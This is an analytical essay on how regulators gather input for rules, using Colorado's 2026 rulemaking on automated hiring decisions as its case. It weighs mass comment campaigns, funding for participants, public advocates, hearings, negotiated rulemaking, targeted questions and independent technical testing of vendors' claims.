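Advocacy groups have long brought in new commenters by writing a form letter and asking supporters to send it. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* used text-matching methods like those in plagiarism software to trace millions of comments on federal rules from 2005 to 2020. Just 100 organisations mobilised more than 80 per cent of them, and most of those organisations lobbied in the same public interest coalitions. Corporate campaigns posing as grassroots movements were rare. Because a few large organisations choose the targets, the letters are concentrated on a few rules. A rule on documenting transcription software would probably get none unless one of those organisations campaigned on it.

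*Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019) summarises a study by Steven Balla and colleagues of about 1,000 mass comment campaigns on EPA proposals from 2012 to 2016. The median campaign produced 408 letters, but a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487. The EPA acknowledged 81 per cent of the campaigns and 79 per cent of the individual letters from companies and organisations. But it referred to each of those letters 14 times on average, and to each campaign only three times.

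The researchers also compared requests with the final rules on five points, including which organisations the rule covered and when it took effect. Organisations' requests matched the actual changes 42 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the campaigns. Better arguments may not explain the whole gap. Campaigns mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter duties or more time, and an agency can grant an extension without rethinking its policy.

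Judge-Lord objects to judging form letters as rivals to legal comments, because this makes the letters look weak when their purpose is to give the comments political support. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long technical comments and a digital team that collects signatures for the same goal. *Policy Influence* therefore compared whole coalitions, but found little evidence that campaigns directly made a coalition more successful. Campaigns did draw in members of Congress, and coalitions with more legislators behind them won more often, but legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business. Groups may also choose to campaign where they expect a particular result, which would hide some of the effect.

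The content of the letters helps explain these results. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, analysed all 88,925 comments on five federal energy and climate rules. The vast majority of individuals' comments were copies of fewer than ten templates. One man opened his comment on a transport rule by describing more than 40 years of cycling to work in five cities, and how drivers had made it harder since the pandemic. The rest of his letter came from a template, so an official skimming the file could easily have missed his own account.

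Holm and Goodwin argue that the law encourages campaigns to give their supporters a thin version of a technical letter, because courts fault agencies for ignoring technical and legal points but seldom for ignoring accounts of daily life. The study counted keywords in only five rules, and the same word can serve opposite arguments. It shows fairly well what individuals wrote about, but not whether the agencies learned anything from them.

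If 5,000 rejected job applicants send a state the same letter asking for fair software, the state learns that many people care, which may matter to an elected attorney general, but not which duty would help the applicants. A single letter reporting that the software got half the words wrong for 40 deaf speakers, and that their employers had no way to find out, would show that the developer should do the testing.

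### Paying groups to take part

Public funding can help people pay for comment letters. In 1975, Congress allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to pay for lawyers, experts and other costs of taking part in its rulemakings. Applicants had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation, and they had to be unable to afford the work. The law capped payments at $1 million a year, and no more than a quarter could go to those the rule would regulate.

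Business critics complained that the FTC was paying its own supporters to take part in its rulemakings. The eligibility test made that likely, because companies that opposed a rule were usually already represented by their own lawyers. Congress tightened the programme in 1980 and repealed the authority for it in 1994. An agency that funds its critics' opponents needs political support, and the FTC had lost much of its support by pursuing ambitious rules against several industries at once.

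California has used a different model since the 1980s. Consumer groups that take part in cases before its utility regulator can claim their costs afterwards if they made a "substantial contribution" to the decision and could not have taken part without significant hardship. The utility pays and recovers the money from its customers. The regulator therefore doesn't have to choose in advance which groups to fund or approve payment for useless filings. But a group has to finance its lawyers and experts until the case ends, and a new organisation with no reserves can hardly risk losing that money if the regulator finds that it made no substantial contribution.

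The California test would also be hard to apply to a comment letter. In a utility case, named parties each submit evidence, and the decision discusses it. In a rulemaking, dozens of letters may make the same point, and even researchers with years to study them can't tell which one changed the text. A grant paid in advance for a defined piece of work, such as a test with deaf speakers, avoids that problem.

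The grants need not be large. Suppose a disability organisation hires a speech scientist for 80 hours at $250 an hour, pays 40 speakers $100 each, and hires a lawyer for 40 hours at $300 an hour, for a total of $36,000. In the earlier illustration with 500 employers, giving both duties to employers cost $9.8 million more than giving the accuracy test to the developer. The grant would pay for itself if it raised the chance of the cheaper rule by 0.4 percentage points.

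Holm and Goodwin think such help would set off an "arms race", in which industry responds to better-funded opponents by sending still more technical material. That is plausible where money is the only limit on what companies file. It is less of a concern when a grant pays for a factual finding. A vendor might send a second 300-page letter disputing how the organisation chose the 40 speakers, but that would not change the error rate found for them.

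### Official advocates

A government can also employ advocates directly. California's utility regulator has a Public Advocates Office that argues for customers, and Colorado has a state advocate for utility consumers. These offices have permanent staff, so they can follow a subject for years and don't have to find a donor for each case.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a similar post at the SEC, the Investor Advocate, who examines how proposed rules would affect investors. The office reports directly to Congress without clearing its reports with the commission, and the SEC must respond formally to its recommendations within three months. Du and colleagues studied 25 corporate governance rules from before and after the first advocate started in 2014, but that is too few to show whether the office reduced companies' advantage.

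A bill in Congress, the Stop Corporate Capture Act, would set up an Office of the Public Advocate to help people who have not historically taken part in rulemaking. Creating such an office can take decades. Congress authorised an Office of Public Participation at the federal energy regulator in 1978, but the regulator did not open it until 2021.

Companies can capture advocates too. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy speaks for small firms in federal rulemaking, and the Center for Progressive Reform has accused it of taking positions from trade associations that large companies dominate. An advocate for small businesses that deploy AI could easily do the same. Shop owners rarely have time to explain how a vendor behaves, while a software association will quickly supply a finished memo on "small business concerns." The office would then repeat a developer's argument as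 its own official position.

An advocate that relies on public money may become cautious, or lose its funding after an election. Finance Watch, for example, a Brussels organisation that opened in 2011 as a counterweight to the banking lobby, has drawn much of its budget from the EU institutions whose rules it comments on. A fixed term and a right to publish, like the one Congress gave the SEC's advocate for its reports, protect such an office only in part, because Congress still sets the budget.

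### Hearings and outreach

Hearings let people speak without writing a legal document. Colorado held its hearing on the morning of Monday, 26 October 2026, in Denver and by video. The Colorado Department of Law's procedure let anyone who attended speak, even without registering. Those in the room went first, and the department could limit speaking time.

The interim draft appeared on 6 October, and people who needed special accommodations had to request them at least two weeks ahead, by 12 October. A deaf applicant who wanted an interpreter therefore had six days to hear about the new text, decide that it concerned her and email her request. The deadline did not disadvantage a company lawyer on the department's mailing list.

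Colorado's right to request a cost-benefit analysis of a draft rule also favours people who already follow rulemaking. According to the Colorado Attorney General's page on the rulemaking, anyone may make this request, but only within five days of the draft's publication in the state register, which few clinics or disability groups read.

Holm and Goodwin propose that agencies seek out the people a rule affects, preferably before drafting it, when accounts of how things work in practice can still change the plan. They suggest hiring staff trained in social work or community organising. President Biden ordered federal agencies to seek out such people in April 2023, and his officials issued guidance that July. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, too soon for anyone to measure what it achieved.

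Agencies can use personal accounts to understand a problem, but they still need legal authority to act on it. The FTC opened the explanation of its 2024 rule on non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining rivals, with 15 workers' stories from the public comments. Four months later, a federal court in Texas set the rule aside because it found that the FTC lacked the power to issue it.

Small deployers need outreach as much as applicants do, and they can answer questions that trade associations won't raise. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter reports that most hiring teams have never written down what their human review of a score involves. Colorado's rules depend on that review. An official who phoned 20 shops and clinics before drafting might have learned this in a week, and could have written a model form for them to keep.

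Federal officials can't always call people to ask for their views, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires White House approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people. The law exempts public hearings and general requests for comment, which leaves federal agencies hearing mainly from those who come forward on their own. The approval rule doesn't apply to states.

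### Negotiated rulemaking

In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency and the affected groups write the draft rule together. Under a 1990 federal law, the agency announces which interests it thinks the rule affects and who would represent them, and anyone left out can apply for a seat. The committee usually has no more than 25 members, and every interest must consent to an agreement unless the members choose another test. The agency can pay the expenses of members who couldn't afford to come. If the committee agrees on a text, the agency normally publishes it for comment like any other draft.

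Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese's 1997 study of the EPA found that it did neither. The negotiated rules took about as long as comparable rules, and six of the 12 that the EPA had finished were challenged in court, a higher rate than for the EPA's significant rules overall. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the method, replied that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and that several of the lawsuits were minor. Even on Harter's account, a small charity would have to send someone to months of meetings, which would cost it far more than writing a letter.

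AI rules might suit the method better than many subjects because the interests don't divide into two camps. An employer can agree with a disability group that the developer should test the system, and with the vendor that no one should have to explain individual decisions. In a meeting, the employer could ask the vendor what it already knows about its system's error rates, and other members would notice if the vendor didn't answer.

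The unanimity rule, however, lets a developer with a seat veto any duty on developers, and the easiest way to reach agreement is to give the work to a group without a seat. A committee with large employers but no small clinics may settle on duties that only large employers can carry out.

Colorado did some of its bargaining before the rulemaking began. The governor's working group wrote a complete bill, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The March text is labeled "Version: KILO", so there were probably ten earlier versions, since K is the eleventh letter. The federal law on balanced membership doesn't apply to a governor's working group, even though lawmakers settled the main division of duties at that stage.

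### Asking each party a specific question

An agency can also get better letters from the people who already write, at almost no cost, by asking specific questions. An open invitation lets each company choose its subject. In July, CCIA wrote at length about which facts should not prove that a developer knows how customers use its product, but it had no reason to describe what developers do know.

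In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law went beyond an open invitation to comment and asked who should hold each duty when a vendor runs the software. Each question has an obvious party to answer it, and officials could check many of the answers.

| Question in the notice | Who can answer it | A check officials could make |
|---|---|---|
| Which party should hold the deployer's duties if a staffing agency runs the software? | Staffing agencies and their clients | Read several of their contracts |
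| Should vendors have to help deployers answer requests for data and correction? | Vendors | Send a vendor a request and time the reply |
| When would a developer not be expected to know the categories of its training data? | Developers, and firms that build on another company's model | Ask what records the developer keeps and what its supplier discloses |
| Which information are deployers most likely to read? | Employers, banks and clinics | Show sample documents to a few of them |

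Specific questions make general answers look evasive, as when a vendor replies "the deployer is responsible" after the department has asked whether the vendor should help the deployer with a correction request. They also make answers easier to compare and let an employer with no lawyer write a useful paragraph about a contract with its staffing agency. The department's questions also reached deployers through their advisers. Ogletree (2026), whose clients are employers, repeated the vendor questions and noted that fuller disclosures from developers could help employers choose their tools.

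An open invitation to comment seldom produces a commitment as specific as SIFMA's proposal for a single accountable deployer. But the department had suggested much of that proposal by asking whether the rules should make deployers responsible for "all Deployer obligations". When officials suggest an answer in their question, they can't treat agreement as independent evidence.

Questions also limit the discussion to what officials have thought of. In the notice, officials asked whether developers should have to disclose that they had done no testing, but not whether they should have to test. They also didn't ask rejected applicants what they would need in an explanation. According to Staney, Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November, although an article by Zweifel-Keegan suggested a day later that they were still pending. By Staney's date, the rules came 24 days after the last letters,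 which left officials little time to follow up on answers they doubted.

### Checking a claim that nobody can know

Many letters about AI duties rely on a claim that something is impossible. According to Crenshaw, the Chamber told Colorado in October that tracing every source of a deployer's data "may be impossible" for companies that make many decisions, and that the rule was "operationally infeasible" where there is a long chain of vendors and developers. Developers say they can't foresee how their customers will use AI. Some of these claims are true, but an official without technical colleagues can't reliably tell which.

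The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal research agency, has shown that an agency can check claims about face recognition software by running it on its own photographs, without needing to see the code. Its 2019 report covered 189 algorithms that 99 developers had submitted. Many wrongly matched the faces of Asian and Black people 10 to 100 times as often as those of white people, while a few of the most accurate showed little difference. These results made it hard for developers to argue that this disparity couldn't be measured or reduced.

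A speech test could work the same way. The agency would collect recordings from deaf speakers, with their consent, and test every transcription product on the same recordings, so it would not have to recruit new speakers for each vendor. Employers could then compare products before buying, and developers would know which limitations to disclose.

Claims about control need different tests for different kinds of AI model. If the maker of a hosted chatbot says it can't stop customers from using it to rank job applicants, an official can open an ordinary account, upload 50 invented CVs, ask for a ranking and see whether the company intervenes. The same claim would probably be true of a downloadable model. The agency could then excuse one developer and not the other, instead of accepting or rejecting the argument for the whole industry.

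An agency that tests interview software should buy it as any customer would, and not ask the vendor for a copy, because the vendor could supply a version that behaves differently from the one it sells. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test and switched on the pollution controls. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured far higher emissions on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after regulators in California had run more tests and the EPA and California had refused to approve the next year's models.

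The EPA and California could refuse approval because the law required their approval before a sale. Most agencies that write AI rules have no such power, and a vendor's terms may forbid customers from publishing test results. Such an agency would need a statute, or at least several vendors willing to take part, as companies do in the face recognition tests.

Good technical staff are also expensive, and AI companies pay far more than governments. Specialists hired from industry may bring its assumptions, and those who hope to return may treat it leniently. Technical units can be easy for legislators to cut. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions since the 1970s, saving roughly $20 million a year.

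Some officials might also stop listening to companies once they have a laboratory, and so lose useful knowledge. A laboratory can measure how well a product transcribes speech, but not how recruiters use the transcript when they are busy, which the vendor's support staff may know well. Testing probably has the opposite effect more often. An agency that has confirmed half the claims in a company's letter has more reason to believe the rest, and a developer with good test results has a reason to submit them.

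Colorado had less than eight months between the signing of its law and the date its rules take effect, too little time to build a collection of recordings and negotiate access to the software. Agencies need this kind of testing in place before rulemaking begins. A small state might do better to share a laboratory with others, since transcription errors are much the same from state to state.
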